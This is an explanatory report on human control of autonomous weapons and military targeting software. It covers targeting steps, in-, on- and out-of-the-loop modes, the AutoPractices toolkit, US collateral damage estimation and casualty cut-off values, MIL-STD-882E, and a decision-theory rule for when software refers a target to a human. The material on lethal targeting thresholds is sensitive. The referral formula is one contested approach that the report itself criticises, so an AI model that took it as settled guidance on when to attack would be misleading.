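# Human Intervention, Risk Thresholds and Record-Keeping in the Use of Autonomous Weapons

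## Autonomous weapons, levels of command and the targeting process

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends targets or actions, but leaves the decision to attack to a person. Armed forces use both. Governments have debated autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), they agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument, without settling its legal force. Commanders who already have such systems in the field must decide now how much risk calls for a human check, who makes the check, and what record to keep.

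Neither term has a universally accepted definition. The wording above is close to that of the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets American policy on such weapons. Just Security, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), pointed out that this definition arguably covers the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has hunted and destroyed radar emitters since the early 1990s. The category is therefore older than the current interest in AI, and a weapon can belong to it without using machine learning.

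No person selects an autonomous weapon's individual targets, so people have to intervene either beforehand, by limiting where and when it may operate, or afterwards, by stopping it. With decision-support systems, a person has the final say, but Ingvild Bode, a professor of international politics at the University of Southern Denmark, doubts that this is enough. At a UN meeting in Geneva, Bode (2026) described "nominal human control", in which people appear to perform important legal and safety functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to perform them. She linked it to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An analyst who approves recommendations as fast as the software produces them is only formally making the decisions.

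Human intervention covers any act by which a person limits, slows, approves, changes, overrides or stops what a system does in use. A person's presence alone is not enough. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* lists similar powers (initiate, monitor, intervene, redirect, terminate) and argues that human command needs them at every level.

### Strategic, operational and tactical command

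Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) describes three levels of command that most major armed forces recognise. Strategic command translates a political aim into military objectives. Operational command turns those objectives into concrete tasks for the forces that fight. Tactical command directs the specific use of units and weapons, including those that come into direct contact with the enemy.

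Strategic leaders might decide whether their forces may use an autonomous weapon in a given war, and under what rules of engagement (the orders that set out when, where, against whom and on whose authority force may be used). An operational commander might confine the weapon to one stretch of coast and to certain kinds of ship. A tactical commander orders a launch on a particular night. Digital Watch compares the process to an iceberg, with the launch as the visible tip and most of the important decisions well below the surface.

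Lena Trabucco, a scholar of AI and international law, illustrated the point in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point with an imagined strike by an armed Reaper drone. The drone detects enemy fighters driving through a remote area, predicts that their vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and asks its operators to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. The drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die. Public discussion would turn to the operator's control over the drone. Trabucco thinks this focus is wrong, or at least too narrow, because a campaign planner had earlier brought the drone into this environment and authorised it to strike in remote areas. Those decisions, and somebody's decision to build or configure the drone to fire if the operator did not respond, had left the operator very little to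 decide.

### One target from detection to assessment

The targeting process runs from finding a possible target to attacking it and assessing the result. In deliberate targeting, staff plan attacks in advance and have time to analyse the information thoroughly. In dynamic targeting, they deal with targets that are found too late for that, and go through largely the same steps in the time available. US forces divide dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Job titles differ between forces, but an invented example shows who does what. Suppose a surveillance drone films a truck on the edge of a town, carrying something long under a tarpaulin.

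*Find.* The drone's sensor operator or an intelligence analyst notices the truck and reports it as a possible rocket launcher. Image-recognition software may have flagged it first.

In the *fix* step, analysts establish exactly where the truck is and what it is. They compare the video with other evidence, such as radio intercepts or earlier images, because a farmer's truck carrying pipes could look much the same from above.

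In the *track* phase, the sensor operator keeps the truck in view while staff in the operations centre move other aircraft to maintain coverage. If they lose it behind buildings and pick up a truck ten minutes later, they have to identify it again.

The *target* step involves the most people. Targeting staff choose a weapon and an aim point and prepare a collateral damage estimate, a structured forecast of the harm the attack may do to civilians and civilian objects. A legal adviser comments. The approval authority, meaning the officer or rank entitled to authorise an attack of that risk, then approves the strike, refuses it or waits.

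The order to engage goes to a pilot, a gun crew or a drone operator, who makes a last check and releases the weapon. If children have walked up to the targeted truck in the meantime, whoever is about to release the weapon is best placed to call off the attack.

*Assess.* Analysts study new images to establish what the weapon hit, whether the launcher still works and whether civilians were harmed. Their findings inform the decision on whether to strike again.

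A decision-support system can do much of the work of finding and fixing targets, and can make recommendations at the targeting step, while the same people keep their roles in the sequence. An autonomous weapon changes the sequence. If a commander sends one out to search for rocket launchers, the weapon performs every step from find to engage on its own. The collateral damage estimate, the legal advice and the approval must then come before launch, when none of the people involved has seen the truck the weapon will eventually hit, so they have to cover every truck it might encounter.

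NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision of the US joint targeting manual that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish. The latest public edition dates from 2018. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

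When troops run into the enemy or defend themselves, they respond to targets that emerge on the spot, outside the targeting process. Digital Watch leaves such direct contact out of its account of targeting, but the law and the rules of engagement still apply to it.

### The legal duties behind an attack

Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions is the main written source for the rules on attacks. The United States has not ratified it, but the US Department of Defense requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates autonomous weapons to follow the law of war.

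Distinction means that an attacker may target only combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A rocket launcher is a military objective, and so is a barn if the enemy stores rockets in it. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The protocol gives no formula for weighing the two. Proportionality is judged by what the commander could expect beforehand, so a wrong forecast does not by itself make the attack unlawful. Precaution requires those who plan and decide on attacks to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military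 one or that the harm would be excessive.

In case of doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as a civilian. A similar presumption protects buildings that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. The protocol gives no percentage at which doubt begins, which makes the rule difficult to apply to software that produces scores. Trabucco observes that an operator may react differently to a display reporting a 95 percent probability that a target is an enemy than to one stressing the 5 percent chance that it is not, although both give the same information. Someone has to decide in advance what score still counts as doubt, and should do so when setting risk thresholds, the levels of risk at which more human involvement, higher approval or a halt becomes compulsory.

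Trabucco argues that the law does not explicitly require a human to control the weapon. It requires any means of warfare to comply with existing obligations, and a weapon that passes legal review may do that without a person approving each shot. Bode sees a requirement emerging in the international debate that people have sufficient capacity to exercise agency, possibly as a condition for complying with the law. Trabucco's argument is stronger on the text. But the duty to cancel an attack is hard to reconcile with a weapon that nobody watches, because cancelling requires a means of noticing that circumstances have changed. A commander who uses such a weapon has to meet that duty mostly in advance, by choosing a place and a span of time in which little is likely to change. National policies describe the human role differently, although an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional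 development journal, traces three allied formulations to one legal basis.

### Approval, veto, or no role after activation

Military writers classify systems by the human's role in the decision "loop". A system with a human in the loop may find, track and rank targets, but it attacks only after an operator approves. A system with a human on the loop, also called a supervised system, attacks by itself unless a person stops it. With a system whose human is out of the loop, nobody has a role after activation.

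| Mode | What happens if the operator does nothing | Nearest US category |
|---|---|---|
| Human approves each attack | No attack | Semi-autonomous |
| Human supervises with a veto | The attack goes ahead | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| No human role after activation | The attack goes ahead, and no one is in a position to stop it | Autonomous |

The middle column deserves the most attention. Trabucco's drone requested approval, as in the first mode, but it fired without receiving an answer, which puts it in the second.

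The US categories match only roughly. The Pentagon counts a supervised weapon as autonomous because it can select and engage targets without further input, even though an operator could override it. Its semi-autonomous category is not limited to weapons that need approval for each attack. It also includes homing missiles that find their target after launch, and weapons that an operator sends against a "specific target group". Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Just Security tests the rule with a swarm of drones launched at a tank formation that scouts had seen twenty minutes earlier, where the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may still attack the tanks individually, or whether the operator's choice of target stopped being valid when the formation broke up.

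The same weapon can also operate in more than one mode. The US company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on each engagement. The Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report on Libya that the drone had attacked there without a data link to an operator, which the manufacturer disputes. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian loitering munition, the V2U, that can reportedly select and attack targets where jamming has cut off radio control. These accounts are contested or second-hand, and outsiders can rarely establish which mode a weapon was in when it struck.

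Jamming also matters because a supervisor's veto depends on a communications link. If the enemy cuts the link, the supervisor can no longer veto an attack. Unless the weapon is designed to break off when it loses the link, it moves to the third mode without anyone ordering the change.

### The nine-stage lifecycle and the AutoPractices toolkit

Much of what an operator can do in those last seconds depends on people who worked on the system years earlier. In IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), a research group of the IEEE Standards Association, the standards body of the main international institute of electrical engineers, set out to identify human decisions and responsibility across a system's whole life. Its framework has nine stages, which may overlap:

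1. Decisions taken before anyone starts to develop the system
2. Research and development
3. Buying the system
4. Testing it, and verifying that it meets its specification and suits its purpose
5. Educating and training people, and fitting the system to its users
6. Weighing political and strategic questions
7. Operational-level command and control
8. Tactical employment
9. A closing review, which leads to reuse or retirement

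An essay published by the Hoover Institution uses this framework to argue that humans have the most control in the early stages and the least at the time of use, when the weapon is most autonomous. That seems right about influence over how the system behaves in general, but less so about knowledge of the particular attack. No designer knows which town the truck will be parked beside. The first people who might know are the commanders and operators in stages 7 and 8.

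The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) recommends practices for the nine stages, covering both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. Bode led the project at the University of Southern Denmark, which published the toolkit in January 2026 in collaboration with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Forty-nine participants from military, technical, legal and other fields contributed through surveys, interviews and workshops, and reviewed the drafts.

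Its central idea is human agency, which the project defines as the capacity to do three things together:

- understand a system's functions and effects in the relevant context, and reasonably foresee them;
- deliberate and decide on suitable actions in time;
- act in a way that can affect the use of the system.

Trabucco's operator may well have understood the drone, but ran out of time to decide and so never acted. Under the definition, a human decision need not be a good one. The project assumes that the people involved intend to respect the law, but a commander intent on unlawful killing could also have all three capacities.

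The project treats operational command and tactical employment in one section because their practices overlap and repeat. A commander who limits a system to certain conditions and an operator who keeps it within them are carrying out the same practice at different ranks. The drawback is that the project leaves open which level should do what. It lists six practices for the two stages:

- A. Keep the use of AI systems to the circumstances and environments that planners anticipated, as far as possible.
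- B. Follow the safeguards that let users recognise when a system is not working as planned.
- C. Apply the risk assessment frameworks, and the forms of human intervention tied to risk thresholds, such as slowing the tempo, overriding or deactivating the system, or having several operators review a targeting decision.
- D. Keep evaluating the system as it changes during use, and pass the results back to testers.
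- E. Log the targeting process, with stricter documentation for systems of higher risk.
- F. Collect information during use, as black boxes do in civil aviation.

The project also marks which parts of human agency (understanding, deciding and acting) each practice supports. Practice A supports all three, B and C support deciding and acting, and D supports understanding and deciding. E and F, the two record-keeping practices, support only understanding. Logs cannot stop the attacks they record, but they can inform later investigations and later attacks.

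The toolkit's practices are informed opinion. They came from consultation, and the project did not test whether they reduce mistaken attacks. Agreement with related work adds little support. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general, listed nearly the same stages in a paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project (2025), but he was one of the 49 participants, and the author note in Bode and Nadibaidze (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, identifies Bode as a co-chair of the IEEE research group. The project warns readers not to confuse its practices with legal obligations. A commander breaks the law of war by attacking the truck without taking feasible steps to verify what is under the tarpaulin, but not merely by failing to keep the kind of log the project recommends.

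## How risk thresholds are set and tied to human approval

The AutoPractices Project wants commanders to tie human intervention to risk thresholds, which must first be set. Armed forces were setting such thresholds for bombs and shells well before AI became a concern. The most detailed public example is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which explains how US forces estimate the harm a strike may do to civilians and when a commander has to ask someone more senior for approval. A newer edition exists, but according to Defense Daily it is classified. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE, has published a manual on the same subject, *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014).

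### Five levels of collateral damage estimation

Analysts start with the collateral effects radius, which is how far from the target a weapon's dangerous effects may reach, allowing for inaccuracy. The area within that radius is the collateral hazard area. If it contains no civilian building or other protected object, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise the estimate at that level is "high", and the analysts move to the next level, where tighter limits on the choice of weapon usually shrink the area.

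1. *Initial analysis.* Analysts confirm that somebody has positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. They then apply a single radius, wide enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. After a low estimate, the commander may use almost any of them.
2. *General analysis of guided weapons.* The radius now covers precision-guided munitions only, and a low estimate limits the commander to those. Analysts planning for unguided bombs or artillery skip this level.
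3. *Weaponeering.* Analysts choose a particular warhead, fuze and means of delivery. A low estimate holds only for that choice or, with guided weapons, for a warhead with a smaller radius.
4. *Refined analysis.* Analysts consider how solidly the neighbouring buildings are constructed. Bombs must explode inside the target building or below ground, so that walls or soil absorb the fragments.
5. *Casualty analysis.* If the area still contains civilian objects, analysts estimate how many civilian casualties the attack would cause.

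Some targets require a casualty analysis regardless of the results at earlier levels. These include facilities with both civilian and military uses, and places where the enemy holds people as human shields against their will.

At the first three levels, a "low" estimate means that a person standing unprotected in the open at the edge of the hazard area, in a summer-weight uniform, has a less than 10 percent chance of a serious wound. At the fourth level, the blast must do less than 1 percent structural damage to neighbouring buildings, assuming civilians are indoors. Risk thresholds therefore apply from the first step, long before anyone counts casualties. Each restriction added to the weapon or fuze to reduce the risk to civilians makes the attack harder to carry out and may expose the attacking forces to more danger.

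The arithmetic at the fifth level is simple:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25, depending on the weapon, its fuze and how close the civilians are. Population densities come from regional tables with separate entries for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. Suppose, with invented figures, that the truck on the edge of town is parked near a two-storey house with 2,400 square feet of floor. Half of the house lies within the radius, and that half is entirely in the outer ring. The bomb buries itself before exploding, so the factor is 0.25. If such houses hold 4 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 1.5 by day, the estimate is 1.2 casualties at night and 0.45 by day. Analysts round the total up, to 2 at night and 1 by day.

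### The casualty cut-off value decides who approves

Under the 2015 method, analysts compare the estimate with the casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which an attack must go to a higher authority. (The worksheet counts "casualties", which can include the injured.) With a cut-off value of 1, the attack on the truck gets a low estimate only if it takes place by day. With a value of zero, even the daytime estimate is too high. The target becomes "5 High", the method's only final "high" result, and the attack needs the approval of the secretary of defense or the president, unless they have delegated that power. Because analysts round up, any fraction of an expected casualty exceeds a cut-off value of zero and requires approval from a higher authority.

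The secretary or the president sets the value for each operation, usually through the rules of engagement. If they give no guidance, the regional commander may set one. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) described the value as a limit on how many innocent people each command may kill incidentally, which varies by region for political reasons. That is a fair description of what a command could do on its own authority, but a higher authority could approve an attack above the limit.

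Even when the estimate is low, commanders must refer "sensitive" targets to a higher level, for instance when an attack could have serious political consequences or effects across a border.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against presenting the method's result as a precise count. The method does not account for unpredictable passing cars and pedestrians, weapon malfunctions, or secondary explosions. They add in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. This matters for AI because a threshold based on expected casualties limits harm around a correctly identified target, but does not protect people who are mistaken for a target.

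A March 2017 attack in Mosul illustrates two of the gaps. Defense Daily reports that US forces bombed a building to kill two snipers on its second floor. According to the Department of Defense, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. An approval step gives the decision to the right person, who can still consider only what the staff have found out.

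Time pressure weakens the procedure further. In dynamic targeting, aircrew or forward observers may make a "field" estimate, typically by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode and want a certified analyst somewhere in the approval chain. For moving targets, they also allow analysts to measure the radius outward from the houses along a road instead of from the vehicle. Analysts can then map the stretches where a strike would count as high risk, even before they know where the vehicle will be. Without a technique like this, it is hard to see how anyone could prepare an estimate for a weapon that finds its own target after launch.

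### Cut-off values from Afghanistan to Islamic State

Casualty limits grew out of a dispute over one strike. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that on 7 October 2001 an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into his car in Kandahar. A military lawyer in Florida objected that four unidentified people were near him. Gersten maintains that they were bodyguards. The general in charge held fire, and Omar drove away. Some months later, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, held a conference to agree on casualty limits in advance. The limit for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30.

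The values then varied with the target as well as the theatre. In Operation Inherent Resolve, the American-led campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the value for most targets was zero until the United States relaxed its rules at the end of 2016. Gersten, the campaign's deputy commander for operations and intelligence, contrasted a value of 30 for Osama bin Laden with a typical value of zero for a low-level commander. The higher values that journalists have reported for Israeli strikes in Gaza have since made the practice more controversial.

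Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, assessed the technique as used in Inherent Resolve. He starts from a tension between treaties that protect civilians from becoming the object of attack and the International Criminal Court's power to punish commanders who recklessly cause civilian casualties. A written cut-off value could plausibly help either side in a prosecution, because it shows both that the commander considered civilian deaths beforehand and how many he was prepared to accept without seeking approval.

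Gersten recalled that when he woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a value of 15, Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best. By his account, referral to a higher authority never led to a refusal. But this is one officer's memory, and he may have asked only when he had a strong case. Having to wake a four-star general probably also discouraged some weaker requests, which would not show up in the approval rate.

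The Pentagon dropped cut-off values in 2018 because, a spokesman said, it had not found them "effective or useful". David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues that a value of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and prolongs wars, giving an enemy like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that lower values reduce civilian harm. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch considered cut-off values useful mainly because setting them forces a discussion of acceptable harm before a campaign starts.

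None of them gave figures that would settle the matter, and few such figures may exist. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst who advises the Dutch organisation PAX, said that the military never checks predicted deaths against actual ones, and that his team had used old census data for Iraq in 2003. The same Pentagon spokesman said it was generally impractical to measure how far a particular estimation tool reduces casualties. Larry Lewis of the research group CNA strongly disagreed, pointing to observed differences between predicted and actual harm. Without comparing the two, nobody can tell whether a cut-off value of 5 corresponded to five actual deaths, or whether to raise or lower it.

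### MIL-STD-882E and the acceptance of risk before fielding

Casualty estimates concern one attack at a time. The US Department of Defense also has a safety standard for equipment, MIL-STD-882E (2012), under which officials accept a system's risks before anybody uses it. It covers accidents of every kind, from a toxic battery to a missile that fires unprompted. Engineers list the hazards, rate how severe the resulting accident would be and how likely it is, and read the risk level off a matrix:

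| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The programme manager may accept medium and low risks. Serious risks require approval from the programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and high risks require approval from the top acquisition official of the service concerned. For serious and high risks, a representative of the future users must also agree.

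The matrix classes even a single death as catastrophic, so it cannot distinguish an accident that kills one person from one that kills a hundred, which is the distinction a casualty cut-off value is meant to make.

Software gets separate treatment, because engineers can seldom estimate how often a program will fail in the way they can for a valve. The standard replaces probability with a measure of how much control the software has:

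- Category 1, autonomous: the software controls dangerous hardware, and nobody and nothing can step in safely in time.
- Category 2, semi-autonomous: the software has control, but independent safeguards have time to intervene. The category also covers displays on which an operator must act at once to prevent an accident.
- Category 3, redundant and fault-tolerant: a command needs something or someone else to complete it, and there are independent backups.
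- Category 4, influential: the software supplies safety-related information, but an accident does not depend on the operator's response to it.
- Category 5: no effect on safety.

Category and severity together determine how thoroughly engineers must examine the software. If an autonomous function could kill someone, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. If they don't do this work, they must record the software's contribution to the system's risk as high, which sends the decision to the most senior official.

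The second category is the useful one for debates about supervised weapons. It depends on whether an operator has time to intervene, not just on whether one is present. Trabucco's drone gave its operator fifteen seconds, and an engineer applying the standard would have to ask whether anyone could safely assess a strike in that time. The standard fits machine learning less well. Reading the code of a trained neural network reveals little about why it mistakes pipes for rockets, because its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. Engineers must therefore rely mostly on testing, which covers only the conditions somebody thought to include.

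### Schemes for weapons that use AI

Several authors have tried to adapt graded thresholds to military AI. Jack Shanahan, who took part in the AutoPractices consultation, proposed a risk framework on the law blog Opinio Juris in 2024. R. S. Panwar, a retired Indian general, developed a qualitative model that ranks systems by risk and reserves the strictest safeguards for the riskiest systems. Two other proposals define risk in sharply different ways.

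Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of academics, start from the human role. They distinguish five levels, slightly adapted from a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- L1: a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- L2: software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
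- L3 to L5: the three familiar modes, namely human approval of each target the software selects (L3), supervision with a veto (L4) and no human role after activation (L5).

The default is L1 or L2. States could agree on exceptions through "if-then" rules based on the weapon's purpose, where it operates and how it behaves, but L5 is never acceptable. L3 may suffice if planners already know the targets and can map them with reasonable certainty. It may also suffice for targets of opportunity in a structured setting, provided a person confirms that no civilians are there. L4 may be acceptable for weapons that defend an occupied site or vehicle against incoming fire, such as the American Phalanx gun and the Israeli Iron Dome. Weapons that loiter over an area, learn from data or operate in swarms require stricter human control because these features make them less predictable.

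This scheme is stricter than the usual idea of a human "in the loop". Most people would consider an operator who approves each attack to be in control, but the scheme classes that arrangement as L3, an exception that needs justifying. This is presumably because someone who picks among several candidates has to look at them, while someone given a single recommendation can easily approve it without much scrutiny. The scheme assumes that people check more carefully when they have a choice, but whether they do is an empirical question.

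One objection to the flat rule against L5 is that it would exclude a weapon like the Harpy even over an empty desert, where the risk to civilians is close to nil. Amoroso and Tamburrini can answer that risk to civilians is only one of their three grounds for the rule. They also want somebody to be accountable for each attack, and they hold that only a moral agent should decide matters of life and death. Both of these grounds still apply over an empty desert, but a reader who rejects them has little reason to accept the absolute rule.

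*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, takes a very different approach, adapting the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's risk framework to weapons. In this framework, four factors determine the size of a risk. Hazard is the source of harm, such as the warhead, the range or an algorithm prone to errors. Exposure covers the people and things within reach, and vulnerability is what makes them easier to harm. Response covers the measures that reduce the harm, such as geofencing (confining the weapon to a set area), remote deactivation or a limit on how long the weapon may operate. These factors interact. One malfunction can set off a chain of unintended attacks, and a long-range weapon gives its operator less time and a poorer view.

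The truck example shows why it helps to split risk into parts such as hazard, exposure and response. The same drone with the same software presents a different risk over open country than over the edge of town, because the exposure changes even though the hazard doesn't. A rating based on the drone alone would miss this difference. Autonomy affects two of these parts, since less supervision adds to the hazard and a working remote shutdown strengthens the response.

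Setting a threshold from a risk estimate requires two further elements. "Risk appetite" is how much risk a community will accept in pursuit of its aims, and "background knowledge" is how good the evidence behind the estimate is. If two recognition systems each misidentify 1 object in 100, one figure may come from ten thousand trials in terrain like the battlefield and the other from a single afternoon at a desert range. A matrix of only severity and probability would wrongly treat the two systems alike because it ignores the quality of the evidence.

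Risk appetite is the weaker element of the framework. Blanchard and colleagues want a legitimate forum of many interested parties to set it, but admit that defining a global community for this purpose is hard. This is especially hard in war, because the civilians exposed to a weapon usually have no say in how much risk the force using it accepts. The framework is also meant to guide regulation. It can support a decision to ban a kind of weapon or permit it under conditions, but it does not specify which officer must approve which attack.

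| Scheme | What it measures | What a higher level brings |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral damage estimation with a cut-off value | Expected civilian harm from one attack | A narrower choice of weapon, then a higher approval authority |
| MIL-STD-882E | Severity and probability of accidents; for software, severity and degree of control | A more senior official to accept the risk; deeper analysis and testing |
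| If-then rules for control | Mission, place and behaviour of the weapon | More human control over each attack |
| Framework adapted from climate policy | Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, set against risk appetite | Conditions on use, or prohibition |

Under the first scheme, the decision to bomb the truck depends on how many people in the house might be hurt and who may accept that number. Under the second, that decision was made years earlier, during procurement. The if-then rules require a person to choose the target if it turns up unexpectedly near civilians. The climate-derived framework would help a government decide whether such a drone should be used near towns at all. A force could use all four without contradiction, and probably should, since each addresses a different question, but only the first two specify who must give approval.

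### When software should refer a target to a human

Suppose that software puts the probability that an object is a lawful target at 90 percent. Should the weapon attack, hold fire or ask? Standard decision theory offers a rule. Call the probability p, the cost of a wrongful attack C_fp (fp for false positive) and the cost of missing a lawful target C_fn (fn for false negative). Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Attacking is the cheaper of the two only if

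p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

and below that value the weapon should not act alone. If a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 99 percent, and an object at 90 percent goes to a human. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold falls to 50 percent.

This formula compares attacking with holding fire and treats asking a human as a fallback. Asking takes time and the operator's attention. If c measures that burden on the same scale as C_fp, and the human would judge correctly, the weapon should act alone only when the expected harm from a wrongful attack, (1 − p) × C_fp, is also smaller than c. With values of 99 for a wrongful attack, 1 for a missed target and 0.1 for a question, the threshold for acting alone rises from 99 percent to about 99.9 percent. The formula therefore gives a minimum, and the threshold should be higher wherever a competent person is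 available to ask. The case for asking is weaker when the reviewer is tired or hurried, because the reviewer's mistakes add to c.

The probability that a flagged object is a lawful target is harder to obtain than it looks, because it depends on how common lawful targets are as well as on the software's accuracy. In an illustrative example, a drone surveys 5,000 objects, of which 100 (1 in 50) are lawful targets. Its software recognises 95 percent of the lawful targets (its sensitivity) and correctly dismisses 98 percent of everything else (its specificity). It therefore flags 95 lawful targets and 98 other objects, so about 49 percent of the flagged objects are lawful targets.

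Because targets are rare, even software with impressive test results would thus be wrong in about half of its alarms. For 99 percent of its alarms to be correct in the same area, with the same sensitivity, the software could raise only about one false alarm per 5,100 harmless objects.

About 98 percent of the same software's flags would be correct in a place where half of the objects are lawful targets, so choosing where to use it can improve the odds more than years of engineering. A second, equally accurate check would also raise the figure from 49 percent to about 98, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's. Two analysts looking at the same blurred image are likely to make the same mistake, and a second algorithm trained on the same pictures probably would too.

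A program's score may not be the probability that an object is a lawful target. Objects scored at "95 percent" may turn out to be lawful targets only half the time, especially if the developers tuned the program on test images in which targets were common. The formula requires a probability, so staff first have to check how often objects with a given score prove to be lawful targets in conditions like those of the operation.

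### Can a number settle proportionality or doubt?

Many lawyers and officers object to this approach. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and a casualty estimate addresses only one side of the comparison, incidental harm. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) is devoted to that side alone. Gersten complained that lawyers watching drone video wanted to quantify a moral judgment that commanders train all their lives to make.

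The formula has a similar problem when it is unclear whether a target is a civilian. The more valuable the suspected target, the higher C_fn and the lower the certainty needed to attack. The threshold would be lower for a suspected army commander than for a suspected private, so a civilian who resembles the commander would have less protection than one who resembles the private. The presumption of civilian status in Additional Protocol I does not weaken with the target's value. Whoever uses the formula should therefore set a minimum probability for every target, however important, and allow the costs to raise it but not lower it.

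Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold only determines who decides whether to attack. The 2015 method supports them, because the last of its five basic questions asks separately whether the harm would be excessive and whether the decision must go to a higher level. With a cut-off value of 5, an attack expected to kill one civilian can still be unlawful if the advantage is trivial, and an attack above the cut-off can be lawful. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that a commander's decision also depends on the law, the objective and the danger to friendly forces.

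Under the written method, the cut-off value is supposed to send discussion of an attack to the right level of approval. According to Gersten, however, Central Command wanted numbers after the Omar episode so that commanders could tell lawyers to stand down when an estimate fell below the limit. Using the cut-off value this way ends the discussion. An institution can guard against this by requiring the officer who approves an attack below the threshold to state the military advantage as well as the estimate, but the pressure to treat a low estimate as approval will be strong whenever time is short.

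The reply also assumes that a person decides whether the risk is above or below the threshold. That is true of decision-support systems, where a high-risk recommendation goes to a general and a low-risk one to a captain. It is not true of an autonomous weapon with permission to attack whenever the probability is high enough and the expected harm low enough, because the thresholds then determine whether it attacks, without anyone weighing the decision at that moment.

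## Limits a commander sets before a weapon is activated

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon cannot weigh each attack it will make, but can decide beforehand what it may hit, where, for how long and how often. The AutoPractices Project asks forces to use AI systems only in the circumstances that planners anticipated, and such limits are the main way to do this. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute that collaborated on the project's toolkit, had examined these limits earlier. Their report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), sorts the measures into controls on the weapon's parameters of use, controls on its environment, and human supervision while it operates. Commanders set the parameters, and control as much of the environment as they can, before activation.

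All of these measures exist because the person who activates the weapon does not know which object it will attack, or exactly when and where.

### What each limit does and how it fails

An autonomous weapon recognises targets by a profile, a set of measurable features such as heat, weight, speed, radar emissions or shape in an image. A limit on target type lowers the risk of hitting civilian objects, and it works best for things that are military by nature, such as warships and incoming missiles. A bridge or a pickup truck is a military objective only in some circumstances, which a sensor cannot determine from its shape. The limit also fails when the profile covers more than the commander intended. In practice, an order to attack "rocket launchers" applies to whatever the software classes as a rocket launcher, which could include a farmer's truck loaded with pipes. Profiles of people are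 the most problematic, because a fighter can become protected from attack within seconds by surrendering or being badly wounded.

Confining the weapon to an area reduces the number of things it can encounter and lets staff study the ground in advance. But a weapon can stay inside the boundary only if it can determine its position, and armies routinely jam or falsify satellite navigation signals. Fragments also fly across boundaries, so the permitted area has to end well short of the nearest house.

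A time limit leaves less opportunity for the situation to change while the weapon is active. How much less depends on the place, since more is likely to change in ten minutes outside a school at the end of the day than in a desert. The commander also has to decide what the weapon does when its time runs out, because a drone that destroys itself over a village, for example, may still kill someone. Boulanin and colleagues list stopping, self-destruction and return to a set area as possible fail-safe actions.

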